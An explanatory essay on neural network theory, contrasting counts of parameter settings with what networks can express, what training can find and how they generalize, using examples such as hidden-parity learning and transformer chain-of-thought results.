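# Why counting a network's possible states says little about what it will learn

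## Parameters, settings and functions

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure starts with random values for the parameters and changes them little by little until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Large language models have billions of parameters, while the networks researchers use to study the basics often have a few thousand.

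A network has a fixed number of parameters, and a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, so the number of possible states is easy to calculate. It is almost always enormous. Some people conclude that such a network can learn anything, others that it can't learn at all because the good states are too rare to find, and others that it will only memorize its examples. People make these arguments about both small image classifiers and future AI systems, and many leave out the same step. That step is easiest to see in a network whose states can be counted by hand.

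A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, the bias. A common type of unit, the "ReLU", outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A *setting* gives a value to every parameter, and the input-output behaviour it produces is a *function*.

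Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on its examples, the loss. The loss has to change smoothly as the parameters change. (The plain number of wrong answers would not do, because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves that number where it was and so gives no hint about which way to go.) For each parameter, the procedure works out the slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This is *gradient descent*. With θ for the setting, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for a small step size, one step is

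θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Most practical versions of gradient descent estimate the slopes from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, and are called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With or without this sampling, each step uses only information about the area around the current setting, and a run of a million steps visits at most about a million settings.

A network's training error is the share of the training examples that it gets wrong. A low training error is of little use on its own, since a lookup table of the examples would have a training error of zero. The goal is *generalization*, which is good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. The network's generalization error is the share of those inputs that it gets wrong.

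### A network small enough to count

A good running example is a network from *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). It has seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 40 ReLU units each, and one yes/no output.

Each of the 40 units in the first hidden layer has seven weights and a bias, which makes 320 parameters. Each unit in the second hidden layer has 40 weights and a bias, which makes 1,640. The output unit has 40 weights and a bias, which adds 41 more and brings the total to 2,001. At 16 bits per parameter, a setting takes up 32,016 bits, so there are 2^32,016 settings, a number with 9,638 digits.

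Seven yes/no inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations. A function describes a behaviour as a table with a yes or no for each combination, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A few of these tables follow a rule that can be stated in a sentence, such as "yes if at least four of the inputs are yes". The great majority look like the results of 128 coin flips.

Settings therefore outnumber functions by a factor of 2^31,888. Some of this surplus arises because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, changes the setting but not the function. A layer of 40 different units has about 8 × 10^47 possible orderings, which is more than the number of functions. Doubling a ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming weights, while halving its outgoing weights, also leaves the function unchanged.

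So counting settings is different from counting functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the rule that takes each setting to its function the parameter-function map. They checked that their network can express almost all of the 2^128 functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that the probability of getting a given function from a random setting varies by orders of magnitude.

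A single unit also has far more settings than functions it can compute. A threshold unit outputs yes when the weighted sum of its inputs is above some cutoff and no otherwise. With seven binary inputs it has eight parameters, which at 16 bits each give 2^128 settings. There are also 2^128 yes-or-no functions on seven binary inputs, but the unit can compute only 8,378,070,864 of them, or roughly one in 4 × 10^28. Storing the parameters at 32 bits would square the number of settings without adding any functions. For this reason, Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, follows earlier work in defining the capacity of such a unit as the base-two logarithm of the number of functions it can compute. For seven inputs that is about 33 bits, compared with the 128 bits used to store the parameters. Xie proved that for large n the capacity of a unit with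 n inputs is n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits, up to a vanishing error, regardless of the precision at which the weights are stored.

### The step a counting argument leaves out

A counting argument uses the size of a space of possibilities to conclude that a learner will or will not end up with some property. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the best-known examples in creationist writing about biology. Creationists count the possible proteins, observe that only a tiny fraction of them work, and conclude that nature could never have found one by chance.

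Suppose the network in the running example is given the right answers for 64 of the 128 inputs. The other 64 answers are open, so 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the examples perfectly. Only about one in 220 billion of these functions gets at least 58 of the remaining 64 inputs right. According to the argument, a network that has learned the examples will therefore almost certainly do badly on the other inputs.

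The arithmetic is correct, and the conclusion holds for a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) simulated that learner in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, and it did no better than chance on the unseen inputs. But when they trained actual networks on the same kind of task, the networks did far better than chance whenever the function to be learned was simple.

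What went wrong is a matter of elementary probability. The chance that a trained network has some property is

Pr(property) = Σ Pr(training ends at setting s), summed over all settings s with the property

This sum equals the fraction of settings with the property only if training is equally likely to end at every setting. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that, since it starts at a particular setting and moves downhill from there. The assumption of equal chances also isn't well defined until we specify whether it applies to settings or functions. When some functions are produced by vastly more settings than others, all settings and all functions can't both be equally likely. A counting argument needs a premise about how training moves through the space of settings, but it usually lacks one.

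Gyges makes the same objection to the creationists. Selection keeps the mutations that work, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For instance, the proteins the human eye uses to sense red and green are about 96 percent similar, so getting from one to the other doesn't require a miracle.

Protein folding is a cleaner example, and its search time has been estimated. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, start from Levinthal's puzzle. A protein chain of 100 amino acids can take at least 2^100 shapes. Trying one every picosecond would take about 10 billion years, yet real proteins find their proper shape within minutes, or hours at most. Ivankov and Finkelstein explain that a folded region forms within the unfolded chain and grows, which keeps the energy barrier low enough to cross. They add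 that the count would predict the folding time correctly if the energy landscape were like a golf course, flat except for a single hole, because the chain could only wander until it fell in. Whether a search is fast therefore depends on whether the landscape slopes toward a good solution, which can't be inferred from the size of the space or from the existence of that solution.

Counting alone can prove that a network cannot compute some functions. Each setting produces exactly one function, so a network cannot compute more functions than it has settings. A network with seven parameters at 16 bits each has at most 2^112 settings, so it misses at least 65,535 of every 65,536 functions on seven inputs, however anyone trains it. This result concerns only what the network can represent, and people usually want to know more than that.

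### Four questions

Theorists have long treated expressiveness, optimization and generalization as separate questions, as *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) does. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, writes a trained network's error as the sum of three terms that follow much the same division. Approximation error comes from the limits of the functions the network can compute. Optimization error is the gap between the loss training reached on the examples and the lowest loss it could have reached. Statistical error arises because the examples are only a sample.

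The usual way to bound the statistical part is to take the largest gap between performance on the sample and true performance, over all functions the network can compute. This bound is useless in the running example, because the network can almost certainly express a function that is right on all 64 training inputs and wrong on all 64 others. Whether training would ever pick that function is a separate, fourth question.

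| Question | Term | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does any setting compute the function? | expressivity | the layout of the network |
| Can training find the function from examples in feasible time? | learnability | the layout, the starting setting, the training method and the function |
| How few examples are enough for a given accuracy? | sample efficiency | all of these, and how the examples come about |
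| Which of the functions that fit the examples does training pick? | inductive bias | the layout, the starting setting, the training method and the examples |

The answers can come apart in every direction.

A threshold unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, cannot compute the function "exactly one of the two is 1". The unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, and outputs yes when the weighted sum plus the bias is positive. Getting the two yes cases right requires w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Getting the two no cases right requires b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, contradicting the first sum. At 16 bits per parameter the unit has about 280 trillion settings, and none of them computes this function. Of the 16 functions on two inputs, the unit can compute all but this one and its opposite, "the two are equal", and it easily learns those 14.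 There are also only four possible inputs, so the failure is due purely to expressivity, not to training or a lack of examples.

Multiplication is the opposite case, where a network can represent the function but training may not find it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to multiply two four-digit numbers. Trained only on problems and answers, it got under 1 percent right. They then trained the same architecture on examples that included the intermediate steps, which they gradually removed until only the problem and answer were left. This network got 100 percent right, so the architecture did have a suitable setting. The network trained without the steps learned the digits at both ends of the answer, then got stuck and never learned the four in the middle. A larger network,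 with 12 layers instead of two, also stayed under 1 percent, although Bai and colleagues cite an earlier attempt with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95 percent. Adding a training target, the running sum of the partial products, let the small network learn the task without any worked steps. The running example had a milder version of this problem. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention in a footnote that plain SGD failed to reach zero training error on one of their tasks, so they used variants of it that did.

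Sometimes two networks can both represent a function and learn it through training, but the one that can represent more functions needs far more examples. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every connection, so a large enough one can represent any function the convolutional network can. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) constructs a task on which the convolutional network needs a constant number of examples, however large the input. On the same task, the fully connected network, with standard training, needs a number that grows at least as fast as d², where d is the number of inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and d² is over 9 million, though the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the actual number of examples.

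Networks can match on all of these counts and still learn differently. Mingard and colleagues trained a deeper version of the running example, with ten hidden layers of 40 units, to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs. They drew the starting weights at random, either with a small spread or with a spread eight times as wide. On the 64 unseen inputs, the networks that started with the wide spread made significantly more errors when the target function was simple, though both kinds did poorly when it was very complex. Counting parameters, settings or functions could not have revealed the difference on simple targets, because all three counts were the same for both kinds of network.

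Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this has little to do with neural networks in particular. If data points lie on a straight line, a polynomial of very high degree can pass through all of them with countless different settings of its coefficients. Adding a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power of x makes the fit a straight line, with the extra parameters still present but almost unused. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which the degree varies. When the polynomial had too few parameters to fit the data, its error on new points depended heavily on how many it had. Once it had more than enough, adding more made little difference.

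## Expressivity, or what a network can represent

A network's *expressivity* is the set of functions it can compute under at least one setting of its parameters, whether or not anyone could find that setting.

### Universal approximation

The most famous result about expressivity is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two colleagues proved the first versions in 1988 and 1989. People often cite it as proof that neural networks can learn anything, but it has nothing to do with learning. It concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

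g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

Here x is a list of n input numbers, A contains the weights going into the k hidden units, b contains their biases, and C contains the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. Each hidden unit applies the function σ, such as ReLU, to the weighted sum of its inputs plus its bias.

If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for every closed and bounded set K of inputs, every continuous function f on K and every ε > 0, there is a number k and a setting of A, b and C such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for all x in K. This is false if σ is a polynomial.

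The theorem puts no limit on k, the number of hidden units. With one input, k can be modest. Suppose f takes a number between 0 and 1 and its slope stays between -1 and 1. Connecting points on its graph at inputs 0.02 apart with straight lines gives an error of at most 0.01. A ReLU network can represent these 50 line segments with about 50 hidden units, because each unit adds one kink.

More inputs can greatly increase the number of weights needed. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) cites a result by Dmitry Yarotsky for functions with n inputs and s continuous derivatives. A ReLU network can approximate any of them to within ε using on the order of (1/ε)^(n/s) log(1/ε) weights. For ten inputs and an error of 0.01, the first factor is 10^20 if the function has one derivative and only 100 if it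 has ten. The size of the network therefore depends heavily on how smooth the function is, which the universal approximation theorem does not take into account.

A simple construction lets a network represent any yes/no function of yes/no inputs. The network has one hidden unit for each row of the function's table where the answer is yes. That unit has a weight of 1 from every input that is 1 in its row and −1 from every input that is 0, and its bias makes the sum exactly 1 on that row. Every mismatch lowers the sum by 1, so the unit outputs zero on all the other rows. The output unit gives a yes if any hidden unit is on. With seven inputs this takes at most 128 hidden units, but with 100 inputs it can take 2^100, or about 10^30.

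Such a network is a lookup table. Constructing its weights requires the complete table, but a learner has only some of the rows. The general theorem guarantees that good weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them from examples. It also guarantees nothing about inputs outside K. For example, a ReLU network with one input becomes a straight line beyond its last kink, so it can approximate a sine wave over any bounded interval but not over the whole real line.

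### Limits from counting

In the universal approximation theorem, the network can be as large as needed to fit the function. A network of fixed size can compute only a limited number of functions. If it has P parameters of b bits each, it has at most 2^(bP) settings, so it can compute at most 2^(bP) functions. There are 2^(2^n) yes-or-no functions on n yes-or-no inputs, so a network that can compute all of them needs bP to be at least 2^n.

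A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits. That is less than 2^44, so the model can't compute every function on 44 yes/no inputs, even though 44 bits is less than a computer uses to store six letters of text. It can compute fewer than one in 2^(1.5 trillion) of these functions. But nearly all of the others have outputs that look like coin flips, and hardly anyone would want a network to compute them.

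The limit of 2^(bP) is usually far too high, because many settings produce the same function. In the running example, reordering the units within each of the two hidden layers gives 40! × 40! settings, or about 7 × 10^95, that all produce the same function, provided that the units in each layer all differ. This redundancy accounts for only about 318 of the 32,016 bits. A single idle unit can account for more. If a unit in the first hidden layer outputs zero on all 128 inputs, its 40 outgoing weights, which take up 640 bits, can have any values without changing the function. A yes-or-no output adds more redundancy, since a small change to a weight often leaves all 128 answers the same.

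For a single threshold unit, a much better count is available. Thomas Cover published it in 1965. Take N points described by n numbers each, in general position, which for n = 2 means that no three of them lie on a line. The number of ways in which a threshold unit can divide them into yes and no is

C(N, n) = 2 Σ binom(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to n

where binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1. Two yes/no inputs give four points, the corners of a square, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is every function except XOR (the usual name for "exactly one of the two is 1") and its opposite.

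With seven yes/no inputs there are 128 points, and the formula gives about 190 billion, well above the true count of 8.4 billion. The formula's result is only an upper limit here because the corners of a cube are not in general position.

Cover's formula also shows how many arbitrary labels a unit can fit. It can produce every labelling of up to n + 1 points, and exactly half the labellings of 2(n + 1) points. When n is large, the fraction it can produce falls abruptly around 2(n + 1) points. For example, a unit with 1,000 parameters can fit nearly all labellings of 1,900 points but almost none of 2,100.

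### VC dimension

Cover's formula applies to one unit. For whole networks, theorists more often use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A set of functions *shatters* m points if it contains a function for each of the 2^m ways to label those points yes or no. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the functions shatter.

A threshold unit with two inputs can shatter any three points that don't lie on a line, but no set of four. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, the unit can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which is the XOR problem again. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the unit can't separate it from those three. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and for n inputs it is n + 1.

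Bartlett and colleagues worked out the corresponding figure for ReLU networks almost exactly. For networks with W parameters and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension d satisfies

c · W L log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C · W L log W

where c and C are constants. The VC dimension can therefore be much larger than the number of parameters, and depth increases it. The proof of the lower bound explains how this is possible. It uses a single weight to store a whole list of labels as binary digits, and the later layers read the digits off. More layers can read more digits.

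This works only if a weight can have as many digits as the proof needs. An extreme example, though not a ReLU network, is a classifier with one parameter a that outputs yes when sin(ax) is positive. Its VC dimension is infinite. For the points 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, we can construct a by writing the desired labels as binary digits, 0 for yes and 1 for no, then adding a final 1, putting "0." in front, and multiplying by 2π. The labels yes, no, yes give 0.0101 in binary, which is 5/16, so a is 5/16 of a full turn. The angle is 112.5 degrees at x = 1, where the sine is positive, 225 degrees at x = 2, where it is negative, and 450 degrees at x = 4, which is the same as 90, where it is positive. Each doubling of x moves the next digit to the front, so a parameter with enough digits can label any number of these points in any way.

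If a has only 16 bits, the classifier has at most 2^16 functions. Shattering m points takes 2^m functions, so the classifier can't shatter more than 16 points. (This construction shatters 15, since the final 1 takes up a digit.) The infinite VC dimension requires real numbers with unlimited digits, which a computer can't store. By the same counting argument, a ReLU network with W parameters at 16 bits each has a VC dimension of at most 16W, however deep it is.

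The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. In the running example, W L log₂ W is about 66,000, but the VC dimension is at most 128 because only 128 different inputs exist. VC dimension is used mainly in classical bounds on the number of examples a learner needs.

### Maximum and typical complexity

Another way to measure expressivity is to look at the shape of a network's function. A ReLU network with one input has a graph made of straight segments. With more inputs, the input space splits into *linear regions*, and the output changes at a constant rate within each one. A network with more regions can follow a more complicated pattern.

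Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. They attribute this to layers folding the input space. Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as the input goes from 0 to 1. Applying that function to its own output gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number. Matus Telgarsky used this kind of construction to make a sawtooth with 2^m teeth from 3m + 4 units. With 34 units, the sawtooth has 1,024 teeth, while a network with one input and one hidden layer of 34 units can produce at most 35 linear segments.

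Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) found in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network can have more linear regions than every shallow network of the same size only if it has more hidden units than inputs. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, so N units allow at most 2^N regions, and a single hidden layer can already reach that number when N is no larger than the number of inputs.

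A bigger problem is that the maximum is a poor guide to how many regions networks have in practice. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of the sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. They then proved that, with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of units. This is because a typical unit switches on or off only a few times along the line, so it adds a few regions instead of multiplying the existing ones. When they trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, the count stayed close to the number of units throughout training, even though the networks reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy on new images.

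*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), a second paper from the same year, extended this to more inputs. On a plane through the input space, the number of regions was about half the square of the number of units, regardless of depth. For three layers of 20 units each, that is about 1,800, compared with a theoretical ceiling of 2^60, or about 10^18. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorize random labels, a task on which extra regions should help, but the number of regions after training was still usually comparable to the number before.

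Their theorem covers the start of training. It extends to later stages only if the weights stay within certain limits, so the evidence for those stages comes from experiments on fairly small networks. Montúfar and colleagues had also pointed out that a small enough change to the weights never destroys regions, so random weights have some chance of producing a very complicated function. But they added that this chance may be very small, and the measurements suggest that it is. Depth does expand what a network can express, but the exponential maximum overestimates the number of regions in a trained network by many orders of magnitude.

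### Transformers with and without written steps

For transformers, the most informative results concern how many steps of a computation the network can carry out one after another. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next token in one pass through its layers. Each layer does more work in parallel on a longer text, but the number of layers stays the same.

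This limits what one pass can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarizes earlier work showing that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority-vote gates, where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

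Suppose a text lists n rearrangements of a row of five cups, and the task is to give the final order. A *finite automaton*, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in, can do this with 120 states, one for each order of the cups. Theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can do it for every n. If so, no transformer can do it in one pass for every n either, whatever its weights. Nobody had proved this belief as of January 2026, when *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) called the underlying separation between circuits of constant and logarithmic depth a fundamental open problem.

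A person would solve the problem by writing down the order after every rearrangement, and a transformer can do the same. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so n written tokens allow n further passes in sequence. Researchers call this a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much it adds:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
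|---|---|
| none | at most TC⁰ |
| about log n | at most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n |
| about n | everything a finite automaton can, and at most what memory proportional to n allows |
| any fixed power of n | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A handful of written steps therefore adds little, while a number of steps proportional to the input length makes the cup problem solvable. The last two rows assume a slightly modified transformer. Every row assumes that the precision of the transformer's internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the text length, whereas in an actual model it is fixed.

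Because of assumptions like that one, seemingly contradictory results can both be true of the same model. Some papers prove that transformers are no more powerful than finite automata, and others prove that they are *Turing-complete*, meaning that they can compute anything a computer with unlimited memory can.

A language model in use has fixed parameters, fixed precision and a fixed context window, which is the longest text it can read at once. With 100,000 different tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 possible windows. If the model always picks the most likely token and has no other memory, its next step depends only on the current window, so it is a finite automaton whose states are the possible windows. A laptop is also a finite automaton, because its memory is finite. A Turing-complete system needs memory that can grow without limit.

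Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that many proofs give the model a larger window or higher precision for longer inputs, and so are about a family of models. They hold the model fixed and vary only what happens to text that doesn't fit in the window. If the system replaces old text with a summary of limited length, it can recognize only what a finite automaton can, so it can't check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same. If it instead keeps the text in a queue, reading from the front and adding each new token at the back, it can do whatever a computer with memory proportional to the input can. A window of two tokens is enough for this. If the model can read and write an external memory of unlimited size, the system is Turing-complete.

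Theorems that seem to disagree often differ in a small detail of this kind. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters at fixed precision can compute anything computable if its window can grow. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a fixed transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its steps. The results are compatible because Li and Wang adjust the signals that mark each token's position as the window grows, while Qiao and colleagues keep them fixed, and at finite precision fixed signals eventually repeat. Qiao and colleagues also show that a transformer with a memory and simple tools is Turing-complete.

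### From what is possible to what training finds

To prove that a transformer can simulate any computer, researchers choose its weights by hand. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, wrote a program that turns a description of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, into a working transformer without any training. Their construction needs only 16-bit precision for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens if the network's depth and width grow slowly with context length, so precision is hardly an obstacle in practice. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) gives similar constructions, without a training method or any claim that training could find such weights.

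Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether their theory helps predict training. They trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a step-by-step search. Models that regularly summarized their progress, and so kept the context short, reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that wrote everything out in one long text failed beyond a certain length. Making these models larger helped, as expected from their theory, while doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference, although precision was the bottleneck in earlier theory. A realistic expressivity result can thus be a useful hint about what to try. But Brösamle and Eckstein also note that transformers are hard to train to imitate finite automata, which they proved a transformer can do, and conclude that expressivity does not in general imply learnability.

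Negative results are much stronger, because they hold for every training method and any amount of data. For example, no one can train a single threshold unit to compute XOR. But negative results often rule out less than they seem to. Even if the belief about the cup problem is right, it rules out only a transformer that gives the correct order in one pass for lists of every length. A large enough transformer could still be right on all lists of up to 1,000 rearrangements, and a smaller one could write out the steps.

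Even the strongest positive results don't constrain learning in this way. They prove that the right setting exists, but training may find it every time or never, because expressivity doesn't depend on the path gradient descent has to take.

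## Learnability, or whether training can find it

A function is *learnable* by a training method if the method can find it from examples in a feasible time. Training can fail for lack of information, when many functions fit the examples equally well. It can also fail for lack of computing time, when only the right function fits the examples but the method would take too long to find it. The number of candidate functions is a good guide to how much information a learner needs, but a poor guide to how much computing time it needs.

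The standard definition of learnability is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The learner receives random inputs with the right answers and chooses a function from a set called the hypothesis class. A method PAC-learns the class if, for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs, it probably (say, with 99 percent probability) produces a function that is approximately correct (say, wrong on at most 1 percent of new inputs). We can make both figures as strict as we like by supplying more examples. The learning is *efficient* if the number of examples and the computing time grow no faster than some power of the input length and of the strictness we ask for.

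### A hidden parity

The *parity* of a group of bits is whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. Suppose every input consists of 50 random bits and the answer is the parity of three of them, but the learner doesn't know which three. There are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible groups, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits of information. Any two groups give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the wrong candidates. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate is left is below 1 in 50,000. A computer can check all 19,600 candidates against 30 examples in a fraction of a second.

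A tiny network can represent the function. If s is the sum of the three bits, then

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

equals 0 when s is 0 or 2, and 1 when s is 1 or 3. This takes three hidden units, which with 50 inputs makes 157 parameters.

Gradient descent depends on small improvements, but with parity a nearly correct guess scores no better than a completely wrong one. A guess with two of the three bits right agrees with the answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with none right. This is close to the golf course from the protein example, which is flat except for a single hole.

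Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved how little the slopes depend on the answer. Let p be the network's output, h the function to be learned, and E an average over all inputs. If the loss is half the squared error, its slopes are

∇L = E[p ∇p] − E[h ∇p]

Only the second term depends on h. It measures how strongly h correlates with ∇p, the list of how much the output would change with each parameter. Different parities are completely uncorrelated with one another, and no fixed quantity can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions. (The squares of the correlations add up to no more than the square of the quantity's own size.) If h is a random choice from N uncorrelated functions, it follows that

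Var(∇L) ≤ G² / N

where G is the typical size of ∇p. With 19,600 candidates, the part of the slopes that depends on the answer is typically no larger than G/140. If the hidden group has 25 of the 50 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10^14 candidates, and the informative part shrinks to about one 11-millionth of G. That is close to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The bound holds for any architecture, so adding layers or units doesn't get around it.

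They also trained networks with ten hidden units per input bit to compute the parity of a random group of the input bits. These networks can represent every parity, but their accuracy fell as the inputs got longer. At around 30 bits, they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

### Learning from averages and learning from examples

Michael Kearns had already proved in the 1990s that parities are hard for a broad family of methods, which he called *statistical query* algorithms. These algorithms work only from averages, not individual examples. Each query returns one average, such as how often the first bit matches the answer, with an error of up to τ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) outlines why parities are hard to learn this way. One query can effectively test only about 1/τ² candidate parities, and there are about 10^30 parities on 100 bits. With an error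 of 0.001, each query covers at most about a million of them, so the algorithm needs about 10^24 queries. Gradient descent on the whole set of examples belongs to this family, because each slope is an average.

A method that uses the individual examples can do far better. Let v₁ be 1 if the first bit belongs to the hidden group and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the other bits. Every example is then an equation,

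v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y

in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 110 random examples almost always determine all 100 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for simultaneous equations, finds them in roughly a million operations. The number of candidates is the same 10^30 as before. The method is fragile, however. If even a small share of the answers are wrong, the equations contradict one another, and researchers believe that no fast method exists for this noisy version. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on that belief.

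The lower bounds do not cover every form of gradient descent either. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) points out that the slopes from individual examples contain enough information to reconstruct the parity, given the right algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent can even learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights, although ordinary training starts from random ones.

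The size of the hidden group also affects how hard it is to find. There is only one possible group of all 50 bits, and there are only 50 possible groups of 49, so neither size takes much searching. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) notes that statistical-query hardness requires both the number of bits in the group and the number outside it to grow. The hardest groups to find contain about half of the bits.

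Networks can learn the parity of a small group of bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network designs on the parity of two, three or four bits hidden among 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, every design solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Networks also learned the parity of three bits out of 50. The number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk) for n inputs, k hidden bits and a small constant α. This growth rate is not far from the statistical-query limit.

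In most of these runs the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then suddenly dropped. While the error was flat, the weights on the hidden bits slowly grew larger than the others. A blind search would sometimes have succeeded early, and none of a million runs did. The loss therefore does slope slightly toward the solution, but the slope gets fainter with every extra hidden bit. In one version that Barak and colleagues could analyse, with n input bits and an even number k of hidden bits, detecting the slope takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. Going from three hidden bits to six in an input of 50 raises the information needed to identify them from 14 bits to 24, but it raises the number of candidates from 19,600 to almost 16 million.

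### Supervising the intermediate steps

A network that fails to learn a task can succeed if the training data include intermediate results. For a parity, these could be the parities of pairs of hidden bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the full group.

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, about 110 million parameters, to compute the parity of 16 hidden bits out of 32. Specifying which 16 bits takes about 29 bits of information. The transformer learned the task easily when it was given intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million steps.

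In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) ran a similar comparison with a one-layer transformer and a hidden group of 32 bits out of 64. They gave it 100,000 examples, although about 61 bits of information are enough to identify the group. When they trained the transformer on the final answers alone, it did no better than guessing, and extra layers didn't help. It succeeded when they scored it on all 31 intermediate results and supplied the correct earlier ones at each step. Each step is the parity of two earlier values, so it has at most 4,371 candidates, compared with 1.8 × 10^18 for the whole problem. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single gradient step can be enough under these conditions.

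Scoring the intermediate results was not enough on its own. When the transformer had to build on its own earlier results during training, its errors accumulated and it failed. A filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones worked solved the problem.

Wies and colleagues proved the much more general result that, with enough intermediate supervision, a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input item by item) can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. But somebody has to supply the result of every step, so they must already know how to do the calculation. For a hidden parity, the labels practically reveal the hidden bits.

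Once a network has learned to solve a problem in steps, it may no longer need to write them out. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity from worked steps and then learn to give the answer in a single step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies the same process and gives a lower bound for gradient-based training on the answers alone. The final network can therefore compute in one step a function that training on the answers alone could not feasibly have taught it.

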